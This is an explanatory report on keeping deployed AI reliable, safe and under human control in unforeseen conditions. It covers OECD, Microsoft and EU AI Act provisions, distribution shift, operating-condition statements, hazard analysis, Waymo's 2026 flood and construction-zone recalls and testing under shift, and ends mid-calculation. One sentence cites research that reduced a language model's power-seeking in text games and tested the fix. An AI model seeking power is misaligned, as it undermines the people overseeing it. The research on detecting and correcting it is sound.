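# Reliability, safety and human control of deployed AI under unexpected conditions

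## What the principle requires, and the terms needed to apply it

Many principles for artificial intelligence (AI) and a growing number of laws require deployed systems to keep working reliably, or to fail without causing harm, in conditions their makers did not anticipate. This requirement has several names, including "reliability and safety" and "robustness". It applies to programs that read X-rays, driverless cars and chatbots that book flights.

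Two features of current AI make the principle harder to meet than it would be for a lift or a bridge. First, engineers fit a model to example data instead of writing most of its rules themselves, so nobody decides in advance what it will do with an input unlike the examples. Second, a model rarely gives any warning of a problem on its own. Given a strange image, a classifier still returns a label in the usual format, often with a high confidence score. Engineers in aviation, medicine and road transport have long had methods for handling unexpected conditions, and much of the work is adapting those methods to systems whose behaviour is learned from data.

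### Three versions of the requirement

Microsoft's training page for developers, *Identify guiding principles for responsible AI*, asks that AI systems work as designed, "respond safely to unanticipated conditions" and resist manipulation. It advises developers to test systems rigorously, and to test them in the real world as well as the laboratory where human safety is at stake. It also advises them to design for accidental interactions between systems and for malicious data, decide when a system should seek a person's input and how it should hand over control, and give users a way to report faults. Microsoft acknowledges that the conditions a system can handle safely are mostly the ones its developers thought of during design and testing. If so, ordinary development will not produce a safe response to unanticipated conditions, and someone has to design one deliberately.

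On a shorter public page, *Principles and approach*, Microsoft asks how a system might "function well" across contexts, including ones "it wasn't originally intended for". This is a much higher standard than responding safely. A car that pulls over in a flood has responded safely, but it has not functioned well. An engineer can plan for a safe response but can hardly promise that a system will function well, so the longer, weaker wording is the better one to work from, though neither has the force of law.

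The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, adopted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in May 2019, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under Principle 1.4, a system should "function appropriately" and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk in normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse", or "other adverse conditions". In May 2024 ministers added that, where a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, people should have the means to override it, repair it or take it out of service safely. This applies whatever the cause, so people should be able to switch off a misbehaving system even if nobody foresaw why it would misbehave.

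The scope of "other adverse conditions" is open to argument. The OECD's commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, describes robustness as the ability to "withstand or overcome adverse conditions", including digital attacks. But when it restates the principle's safety requirement, it lists only normal and foreseeable use or misuse. A government could therefore quote the commentary to limit the duty to what is foreseeable, or the principle to argue for a broader duty. The question is unlikely to reach a court, because OECD recommendations are political commitments to do one's best and do not bind anyone legally.

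The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is legally binding. Its main safety duties concern "high-risk" systems and fall mostly on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. Article 15 requires providers to design these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and providers may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this. Providers must also state accuracy levels in the instructions for use and protect the systems against attacks such as poisoned training data. If a system keeps learning after release, they must guard against feedback loops in which biased outputs become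 later inputs.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to spot "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must stay alert to their own tendency to trust its output too readily (automation bias). They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Whether this kind of oversight works is a separate, empirical question.

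Article 14 directs oversight at risks from the intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The resilience clause of Article 15 has no such limit, so it can also cover unforeseen conditions. However, it calls for systems to be "as resilient as possible" without specifying how much resilience is enough.

### The European dates and the missing standards

Providers do not yet owe any of these duties. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The regulation bears the date 8 July 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, puts its entry into force at 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

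- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit assessment, recruitment or critical infrastructure. The earlier date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The earlier date was 2 August 2027.

Lawmakers did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 15. In the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, the amendments skip from Article 11 to Article 17. Other amendments affect where the two articles apply. AI that serves only convenience or performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For medical devices and some other products, the Commission can limit Articles 9 to 15 where the sector's own law protects people at least as well, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Neither article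 applies directly to cars or aircraft. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the laws for those sectors are expected to include corresponding requirements "in due course".

The same preamble lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. An "appropriate level" of robustness is hard to apply until someone specifies how to measure it, which EU law leaves to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, draft these at the European Commission's request. Once a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the matching legal duty. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists risk management, human oversight and robustness among the areas for which it requested standards.

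The drafters missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure that would let an AI draft skip the final vote if its public consultation had a positive result. A year later, the European Parliament briefing lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. That standard was not approved in its first consultation, which closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026).

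The risk management standard is the furthest along of the three that matter most here. It was in public consultation until 30 July 2026 (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, 2026). The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels", so providers will still have to choose those levels themselves.

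In February 2026, a single draft covered human oversight, logging and transparency. The drafters then split the series. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed human oversight as a separate part still in development. The May draft on risk management still relies on the combined document.

Robustness is the least settled. In February, one part covered both robustness and accuracy. The July list of major standards has no part with robustness in its title. The new fourth part, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows as starting on 4 August 2026, is titled only "Accuracy". The robustness specifications may reappear inside one of these parts. ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, already exists, but following it does not bring the legal presumption.

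Outsiders struggle to follow the development of EU standards for AI because confidentiality rules cover the drafts while work continues. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised this with the Commission on 27 November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Reliability, safety and robustness

The three texts use these words loosely, but testing a system requires precise definitions. *Reliability* is the probability that a system does its task correctly, for a given time or number of uses, under stated conditions. These are its *operating conditions*, which car makers call the operational design domain. *Safety* is the absence of unreasonable risk of harm, whether or not the task gets done. Risk here has two components, taken from the draft European standard: the probability of harm and its severity.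 *Robustness* is how well performance holds up when inputs or conditions change.

An invented example shows how much the three can differ. A clinic tests three programs that read chest X-rays. Each program either issues a report or refers the image to a radiologist. The clinic runs 1,000 images from its usual scanner through each program, then 1,000 from a new scanner.

| Program | Usual scanner: right / wrong / referred | New scanner: right / wrong / referred |
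|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 299 / 1 / 700 | 50 / 0 / 950 |
| Bold | 985 / 15 / 0 | 880 / 120 / 0 |
| Steady | 800 / 200 / 0 | 795 / 205 / 0 |

If the task is to report correctly on every image, Bold is the most reliable on the usual scanner, at 98.5%, compared with 29.9% for Cautious. But if a wrong report can send a patient home with a collapsed lung, Cautious is by far the safest of the three because it so often declines to act. Steady is the most robust, since its rate of correct reports falls by only half a percentage point on the new scanner, against 10.5 points for Bold and almost 25 for Cautious. That is not a good reason to buy it, because Bold still gives more correct answers on the new scanner. Robustness measures only how much performance drops, not how good it is after the drop.

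How robust Cautious looks also depends on the measure. A vendor could advertise it as 99.7% accurate by counting only the 300 images it reported on. The program looks fragile to a buyer who tracks correct reports, but very robust to one who tracks wrong reports, which stayed near zero. Anyone claiming robustness therefore has to specify which quantity holds up and under what change. The safety of Cautious also depends on a radiologist having time for 950 referrals, because referred X-rays go unread when nobody is on duty, as may happen overnight.

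### Three ways for the data to change

Replacing the scanner is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. Write *x* for an input and *y* for the correct answer. Developers train on pairs from one joint distribution, p_train(*x*, *y*), and users supply pairs from another, p_use(*x*, *y*). Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

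p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) · p(*y*|*x*) = p(*y*) · p(*x*|*y*)

The three standard kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

- **Covariate shift**: p(*x*) changes and p(*y*|*x*) stays the same. The clinic begins to X-ray children, so the images look different, but a given image still means what it meant before.
- **Label shift**: p(*y*) changes and p(*x*|*y*) stays the same. A winter outbreak raises the share of patients with pneumonia, though pneumonia looks on film as it always did.
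- **Concept shift**: p(*y*|*x*) changes. The hospital lowers the size at which it treats a lung nodule as urgent, so the same image now needs a different answer.

Label shift and concept shift overlap. By Bayes' rule, p(*y*|*x*) = p(*x*|*y*) · p(*y*) / p(*x*), so a change in how common pneumonia is also changes the probability of pneumonia given an image. By convention, engineers use "label shift" when only the frequency of each condition changes and its appearance stays the same, and "concept shift" when the relation between appearance and condition changes.

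Label shift can do harm even when the model works exactly as before. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a program flags 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients. When 5% of patients have pneumonia, about 0.6% of the images it clears come from patients with the disease. When 20% have it, the share is 2.7%, more than four times as high. A clinic that had judged the first figure tolerable would then be running a higher risk than it had agreed to.

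Covariate shift causes errors even though the true relation between image and illness has not changed, because the model learned only an approximation of that relation, and learned it worst where examples were few. If the training data included some children, developers can estimate the error in use by weighting each test result by p_use(*x*) / p_train(*x*), which counts children's images more heavily. Where p_train(*x*) is zero, the ratio is undefined and the method cannot estimate the error. Many *out-of-distribution* inputs, those drawn from a different distribution than the training data, lie in or near such regions.

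These differences affect how each shift can be detected. Covariate shift is visible in the inputs alone, so a program can monitor for it without knowing the correct answers. Label shift usually changes the mix of outputs. Concept shift may leave both inputs and outputs looking unchanged, so detecting it requires the correct answers, which in medicine can arrive months later.

### Specified, foreseeable and unforeseen conditions

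Distribution shift describes what changed. Responsibility depends on a second question, whether anyone expected it, and here conditions fall into three groups.

*Specified* conditions are those the maker has written down, such as adult patients, two named scanner models and a radiologist on call. In the AI Act they are part of the "intended purpose". The draft risk-management standard follows the Act in tying this purpose to the "specific context and conditions of use" in the provider's own documents. These documents include sales material, so a carelessly worded brochure can widen a provider's duties.

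*Foreseeable but unspecified* conditions are missing from the documents, although a competent maker would have thought of them. For example, a nurse in a hurry might photograph an X-ray film with a phone and upload the photo. The Act's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers part of this group. It includes misuse that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems, and the draft standard adds that the misuse can be intentional or unintentional. The test is what a maker should have expected, whether or not it did.

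*Unforeseen* conditions are ones that a reasonable effort to list hazards would have missed. By the spring of 2020, for example, doctors using a program trained on lung images from 2018 would have been giving it images of lungs damaged by COVID-19, a disease unknown when the program's makers wrote its specification. But epidemiologists had warned of a new respiratory pandemic for years, so "a new lung disease" was foreseeable even though COVID-19 was not. Whether a condition counts as foreseeable therefore depends partly on how specifically it is described, and a hazard list written in broad terms covers more than a list of particular scenarios. What is foreseeable also changes over time, because once an accident of a given kind has been published, developers can foresee another like it.

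### Whether a duty can cover the unforeseen

The principle also requires safe behaviour in the third group. A sceptic could reasonably object that nobody can test a system against an unforeseen condition, because the tester must first describe the condition, and it is then no longer unforeseen. A duty that nobody can specify or test either has no practical effect or lets people blame makers with hindsight. Microsoft seems to concede part of this objection when it admits that behaviour largely reflects what developers anticipate.

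The reply is to stop treating it as one duty. "Handle the unforeseen" is not testable, but it divides into five tasks that are.

| Duty | What an outsider can check | Where the texts ask for it |
|---|---|---|
| Widen what is foreseen | The list of hazards, the method behind it, who took part | AI Act, Article 9 (risk management); Microsoft on domain experts |
| Notice departures | How often a monitor raises the alarm on unfamiliar inputs, and how often it does so for nothing | AI Act, Article 14; Microsoft on verifying behaviour in actual conditions |
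| Respond safely to not knowing | What the system does when a tester forces the alarm | Microsoft's "respond safely"; AI Act, Article 15 |
| Let people intervene | Time from alarm to completed stop, in a drill with ordinary staff | OECD Principle 1.4; AI Act, Article 14 |
| Learn afterwards | Logs, incident reports, time from report to repair | OECD Principle 1.5 (traceability); AI Act, Articles 12 and 72 |

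The division is more than a change of labels, partly because "unforeseen" is always relative to somebody. An independent team can measure how the design copes with surprises by choosing conditions that the developers do not know about and running the system through them. The resulting sample of surprises is biased towards what testers can imagine, but it is much better than having none.

A safe response also need not depend on the cause. A fuse breaks the circuit when the current passes a limit, so the electrician does not have to predict which appliance will fail. In AI systems, a *runtime monitor* can work similarly. It watches conditions, inputs, internal states or outputs while the system runs. When it raises the alarm, the system switches to its *fallback*, which is what it does when it can no longer do its task safely. Testers can trigger the alarm artificially a thousand times and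 check what follows each time, without knowing what will trigger it in real use.

The objection is partly right. A monitor reacts only to what it measures, so one that checks whether images look familiar would miss the hospital's new rule about nodules. A fallback also works only under certain conditions. The Cautious program relies on a radiologist, who may fall ill in the same flu epidemic that fills the clinic with unusual X-rays. A provider can therefore carry out all five tasks honestly and still see a patient harmed in a way nobody imagined. Dividing the work into these tasks lets an inspector distinguish that provider from one who never looked for problems, but it does not settle how much effort on each task is enough.

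The tasks also depend on one another. The monitor's builders need a written boundary to decide what counts as a departure, and investigators need the same document afterwards to judge whether the system had left the conditions its maker stated or failed inside them.

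## Stating the operating conditions and the hazards outside them

A statement of operating conditions, or operational design domain (ODD), is a written boundary on where and when a system is meant to operate. California's rules define it as the domain in which a system "is designed to properly operate", including area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day. A manufacturer must declare its ODD when it applies to put driverless cars on public roads, and must apply again before it enlarges the area, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

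### A real statement and its gaps

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, attached its California statement of operating conditions to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The statement covers every kind of road a taxi or delivery car can reach, from freeways to car parks, at all speed limits and all hours. It covers "all rain, fog, and other conditions", but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. Maps show the area covered. Waymo may change the limits at times for some or all of its cars, for example around certain road features or in certain weather.

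Only the map gives a limit that an outsider could check. The statement doesn't put a number on "widespread". It includes "all rain" and mentions neither water on the road nor roadworks, so a storm that floods a street is inside the conditions. An investigator checking whether a car failed inside or outside its conditions will nearly always find that it was inside them.

In Waymo's defence, such a broad statement makes it hard for the company to deny responsibility for a crash by calling the circumstances unusual. But the public statement does not list the adjustable limits, which are the ones that matter from day to day. An inspector checking a particular trip would need to know the limits in force at the time. A maker that adjusts its limits should therefore keep both a document stating the outer boundary and a time-stamped record of the current limits inside it.

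### Writing limits that someone can check

A simple way to test a statement of operating conditions is to give two inspectors the log of the same journey and ask each separately whether the vehicle stayed within those conditions. If they disagree, the wording is too vague. To pass, the statement needs to give each attribute a measurable limit and a way for the system to detect that it is approaching that limit. Here is part of an invented statement for a driverless hospital shuttle with a top speed of 60 km/h.

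| Attribute | Limit | How the shuttle knows |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped roads between the hospital and the station | Satellite position, checked against the map |
| Weather | Rain up to 10 mm an hour; no snow or ice | Rain gauge on the roof, road thermometer, forecast |
| Standing water | No more than 5 cm deep | Cannot measure it; three low-lying streets close after 15 mm of rain in a day |
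| Visibility | At least 40 m | Distance at which it detects roadside posts already on the map |
| Users | Seated passengers; children only with an adult | Booking details, seat sensors, cabin camera |
| Sensors | All cameras and laser scanners clean and working | Self-test every second |
| Infrastructure | Working link to the control room; no unlisted roadworks | Test signal; city permit records; cone detection |

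The 5 cm limit in the row on water is easy to check with a ruler but hard for the shuttle to monitor, because a camera 40 metres away shows only a shiny surface. The shuttle's makers therefore use rainfall and a map as a proxy. This proxy will close dry streets after harmless storms and miss a burst water main on a sunny day. A precise limit is of little use if the system cannot observe it, so the statement of operating conditions should identify which limits rely on a proxy.

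The shuttle also needs a warning level before each limit. If it reacts only when rain reaches 10 mm an hour, it may already have passengers aboard and nowhere safe to stop. Refusing new trips at 8 mm an hour leaves time to finish the current one, as long as the rain does not strengthen faster than the makers assumed.

Limits can also be safe one at a time and unsafe together. The distance a vehicle needs to stop is roughly

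d = v·t + v² / (2μg)

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before it brakes, μ the grip of the road and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Take a delay of half a second, a grip of 0.7 on dry road and 0.4 on wet. At 60 km/h the shuttle needs about 29 metres when dry and 44 metres when wet. A foggy, dry day with 40 metres of visibility is safe, and so is a wet day with a clear view. On a wet and foggy day the shuttle cannot stop within the distance it can see, although it has broken none of the limits in the table. A joint rule that lowers the top speed to 50 km/h brings the stopping distance down to about 32 metres.

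A team cannot discuss every combination of operating conditions. Seven attributes with three levels each give 2,187 combinations but only 189 pairs of levels, which a team could review in a few days. Reviewing pairs alone will miss hazards that arise only when three conditions occur together.

A statement of operating conditions can also fail by being too narrow. If each of the shuttle's seven limits independently rules out 10% of trips, only 48% remain. A hospital that bought the shuttle to move patients would then face pressure to run it outside the stated conditions, or to keep a second service that could have done the whole job. The maker also has a legal motive to write a narrow statement, because each exclusion gives it another way to blame the user. A buyer should ask what share of last year's trips would have met the stated conditions.

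### Limits on the world and limits on a model's inputs

Most of the table describes conditions in the world, but a neural network receives only numbers from sensors, and limits defined for one do not translate neatly into limits for the other. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for a program that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands.

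Limits on an aircraft's position and angle convert well into limits on its camera images, because geometry gives the range of places and shapes the runway can take in the picture. Weather limits are harder to convert. Engineers can set limits on brightness or contrast, but dusk, a dark cloud and a wrong camera setting may all produce the same dim image, and perhaps only one of them breaks an operating limit. Official definitions of operating conditions also differ on what the limits apply to. California's applies to an automated function or system, while the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's applies to the AI component inside a larger system.

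An input can therefore lie inside the stated conditions and still be unlike anything in the training data. A sofa in the shuttle's lane on a dry afternoon breaks no limit in the table, but the developers may never have trained the network on one. An input can also resemble the training data but lie outside the stated conditions. The developers may have trained the network on snowy images from another town, while the statement excludes snow because nobody tested the brakes on ice.

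Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the operational design domain (ODD) because safety authorities recommend collecting data to represent conditions specified beforehand, though they note that in theory neither has to contain the other. Developers can check how well they have followed this recommendation by counting the training and test examples for each listed condition and each important pair of conditions. Where a count is zero, they can collect data or tighten the ODD's limits.

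Engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot write a full specification, for instance of everything a pedestrian might look like. A statement of operating conditions can limit the streets and the weather, but it cannot list every acceptable image. A system may therefore need one runtime monitor for its stated conditions and another for unfamiliar inputs.

### Searching for hazards

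People who write a statement of operating conditions can exclude only the dangers they have thought of, so they need a method for finding them. The oldest in common use is *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the late 1940s. Engineers go through a system part by part and write down how each part could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. Many teams then score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. The result can be misleading, because a deadly failure that is rare and easy to notice might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and rank below a modest one that scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

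A more basic weakness of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for AI is that it is designed to find parts that break, usually one at a time. A network can mistake a flood for a puddle even when every part works as built. Teams can apply FMEA to functions instead of parts ("fails to stop for water"), which helps, but they still have to think of the function first.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead focuses on how a system is controlled. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including remote staff and road crews, and show the commands each controller gives and the information it gets back. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow from giving it, not giving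 it, giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might act that way, such as a false belief about the road.

The command "change lane" is harmless when the shuttle is on an open road but dangerous beside a closed lane, even if nothing breaks. FMEA could easily overlook this. STPA, though, produces long lists without probabilities, so a team needs another way to decide what to fix first. Its results also depend on the diagram. If analysts leave out the contractor who sets up the cones, they will probably miss the hazards that start with the contractor.

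ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers harm caused by a system in which nothing has broken. Such harm can come from a gap in the specification, an inadequate sensor or algorithm, or misuse that the maker could have foreseen. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the known hazardous area by improving the design or by excluding scenarios from the operating conditions. They reduce the unknown hazardous area by using analysis, simulation, track tests and long drives on public roads to find hazardous scenarios, which they can then address in the same ways.

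Nobody can measure the unknown area directly, but a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough estimate. If a team has logged *N* unusual events, and *n* types of event have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about *n*/*N*. With 5,000 events and 60 types seen once (invented figures), that is 1.2%. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so a team must start again when the shuttle moves to another town. It also measures only how often new types of event occur, not how severe they are, and the worst ones may be too rare to appear in any amount of driving a company can afford. ISO 21448 organises the search well, but a team can follow it carefully and still miss a fatal scenario.

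### The flood recall

TTNews reported that on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. In a defect notice filed with the US road safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow but not stop for such water, and could then lose control. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns them all, so it could change them without asking customers to bring them in.

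The hazard was known in the sense of ISO 21448, since the car already had some means of detecting deep water. The failure was in the response, which an STPA analyst would record as a stop command that the controller did not give. Waymo left the cause field blank in the filing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software's depth estimate was too uncertain, whether it rated a sudden stop on a fast road as more dangerous, or whether something else happened.

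Waymo narrowed the conditions the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars from driving when and where fast roads were more likely to flood. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one. On 11 May the regulator, NHTSA, replied in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). It marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report. No amended report describing a final remedy seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

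Flooding continued to cause problems after the restriction. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas over extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). On 18 November, several cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo said that it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in the incident registry The Machine Record. It paused service at about 11 a.m. Waymo had the right warning but kept some cars out for too long. The following Monday, it stopped service in the city ahead of forecast rain and unusually high tides, according to KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Pauses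 San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026).

### The construction-zone recalls

The second case began in Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), amended on 2 July, lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each, a car failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into planned roadworks. From 20 April, Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviewed the events and restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

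On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

The two sets of events had the same result but different causes. In Phoenix the cars missed a sign, and better information about planned closures would have helped. In the Bay Area, at least some cars may have treated a closed lane as an escape route. A team that recorded the April hazard as "misses ramp closure signs" would have fixed only the first problem. If the team had instead written "enters a closed lane by any route", it would have looked for the second as well.

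Waymo's software update addressed both causes of the May events. The new version recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff help more. It started the update on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

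It was not enough to prevent eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 10 November, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November, and that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. A new recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo was still working on its remedy in late November and said that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

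There were 13 listed events in 38 days before the software remedy and 11 in 40 days after it. The later events show that the hazard remained after the company had judged it safe to return. The counts do not prove that the remedy had no effect, because the fleet had grown and the new recall may define an event differently. Outsiders also cannot calculate a rate, since neither count comes with the number of freeway miles driven or construction zones passed.

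### Narrowing the conditions, improving the system or accepting the risk

Narrowing the operating conditions is the fastest option. Waymo did it within a day in April, without needing to understand the cause first. But passengers lose service, and over a holiday weekend in May they could not take a Waymo to San Francisco's airport by freeway. Some of the risk also moves elsewhere, because a car kept off the freeway must use streets with junctions and pedestrians. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If so, pausing service may push passengers into more dangerous cars. But the human comparison that Waymo cites in its California letter is for surface streets, so it doesn't show whether this is true on freeways.

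Improving the system keeps the service useful and addresses the hazard wherever it occurs, even in places that nobody could have identified from a forecast or map. But it takes longer, and engineers can fix the wrong cause or create a new fault. The last car was updated 41 days after the second freeway restriction.

Operating limits and better software work better together than either does alone, but the gain is smaller than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet would meet 1,000 dangerous floods a year without operating limits. Limits based on weather forecasts and maps prevent 95% of these encounters, leaving 50. Better software handles 90% of floods safely, which would leave 5 if the two measures failed independently. But the floods that forecasts and maps miss are likely to be unusual, such as a burst main at night, and developers will have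 few examples of them. If the software handles only half of those safely, 25 remain.

Accepting a risk is sometimes reasonable, and every working system involves some. Waymo's April restrictions targeted higher-speed roads, where water can make a car lose control. A car that stalls in a flooded city street is less likely to hurt its passengers, but it can block an ambulance and endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Makers often accept a risk by default when they leave a condition out of the statement. They should record the decision and who approved it, with an estimate of how often harm would occur and who would suffer it. This record is more important because the draft European standard lets the provider set the acceptable level of risk.

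A company that narrows its system's operating conditions must also decide when to widen them again. Waymo reopened freeways nine days after it began installing new software, and by November its cars were driving in closed lanes again. California's restriction will remain until the company corrects the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). To show that a new software release has corrected it, Waymo will need evidence from closures that its engineers did not use to design the fix.

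## Testing performance when conditions change

Engineers who fix a fault usually test the new version on recordings of that fault, and it nearly always passes. Users need to know how the new version performs on cases the engineers never saw. The usual test set gives little help, because developers often create it by setting aside a random part of their data. The test cases then come from the same streets, hospitals and months as the training cases, so a good result shows only that the model works when conditions stay the same.

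### Splitting the test data

Developers can learn much more from the same data if they divide it by condition, site and time before training begins. To split by condition, the makers of the invented hospital shuttle label each recording as dry, wet or foggy and count errors separately for each. To split by site, they keep every recording from one town out of training and test on that town. To split by time, they train on recordings up to June and test on later ones, which shows the effect of anything that changed in between, such as the season or a new camera. Related recordings have to stay on the same side of the split. Two video frames a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture, so a model trained on one is barely tested by the other.

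The makers should then report accuracy for the worst group as well as the average. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares programs that detect fake news on Weibo, a Chinese social network. One program was 88.65% accurate overall, but its accuracy ranged from 97.37% on military stories to 75.00% on science. Two others had almost the same average, 91.58% and 91.63%, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% in their weakest subjects, a difference a buyer would miss by looking only at averages.

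The worst group's score can also be low by chance. If a model is 90% accurate on every group and a team tests it on 20 groups of 50 cases each, the worst group will typically score about 82%. Before trying to improve the model's performance on that group, the team should test it again on new cases from the group. The later discussion of evidence covers how many cases a claim needs.

A team can come closest to testing for the unforeseen by holding out a whole condition during development. The shuttle's makers might develop the system without any recordings of roadworks, then test it on roadworks. They can repeat this with other conditions, such as fog and night driving. The average drop in performance estimates how much worse a system built this way would do in a condition nobody thought of. But the estimate is for the development method rather than the final product, which the makers will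 sensibly train on all their data.

A held-out condition is useful only as long as nobody uses it to make decisions. If the makers build ten versions and keep the one that does best on roadworks, they have fitted the product to roadworks. They need a second held-out condition for choosing between versions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) makes the similar point about research that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among the resulting models.

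Engineers should test a repair on held-out cases that share the mechanism of the original fault but look different. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) applies this rule to language models. A team that had reduced a model's power-seeking in one set of text games tested the model on other games. For some faults, the tests used a different dataset or task format. If a self-driving car drives into closed lanes, engineers could develop the fix using closures marked by cones and test it on closures marked by barriers or police.

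Performance under one held-out condition may still be a poor guide to performance under another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) checks this by measuring a language model repeatedly during training, on ordinary data and on several held-out sets. The researchers remove the part of each held-out result that ordinary accuracy explains and calculate whether the remainders rise and fall together. If they don't, success on one held-out set adds little to what ordinary accuracy already predicts about success on another.

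Simulated faults and corruptions let testers cover conditions that are rare or dangerous to record. Testers can blank a camera, freeze its last image, add blur or delay one sensor by half a second. They should increase the severity in steps, because a difference between models may not show at a single mild level. *CNS-Bench* (2025) varies severity this way for changes such as snow and cartoon style. It tested an image classifier based on a diffusion model, a type of network better known for generating pictures. That classifier lost 10.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, compared with 5 and 7 for two conventional classifiers, and the difference grew with severity. Simulated snow differs from real snow, so good results should be confirmed on at least some real recordings.

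The whole set of tests has to run again after every change to the model, a sensor, an alarm threshold or the software that prepares the inputs. Suppose a shuttle's vision model is 98% accurate in clear weather and 80% in fog, and 5% of trips are foggy. An update raises accuracy in clear weather to 98.8% but lowers it in fog to 75%. Average accuracy rises from 97.1% to 97.6%, even though the model has become less accurate in fog, where it was already weaker.

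### What an average assumes

An average is correct only for the mix of conditions that produced it. The same invented model, before the update, has an error rate of

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

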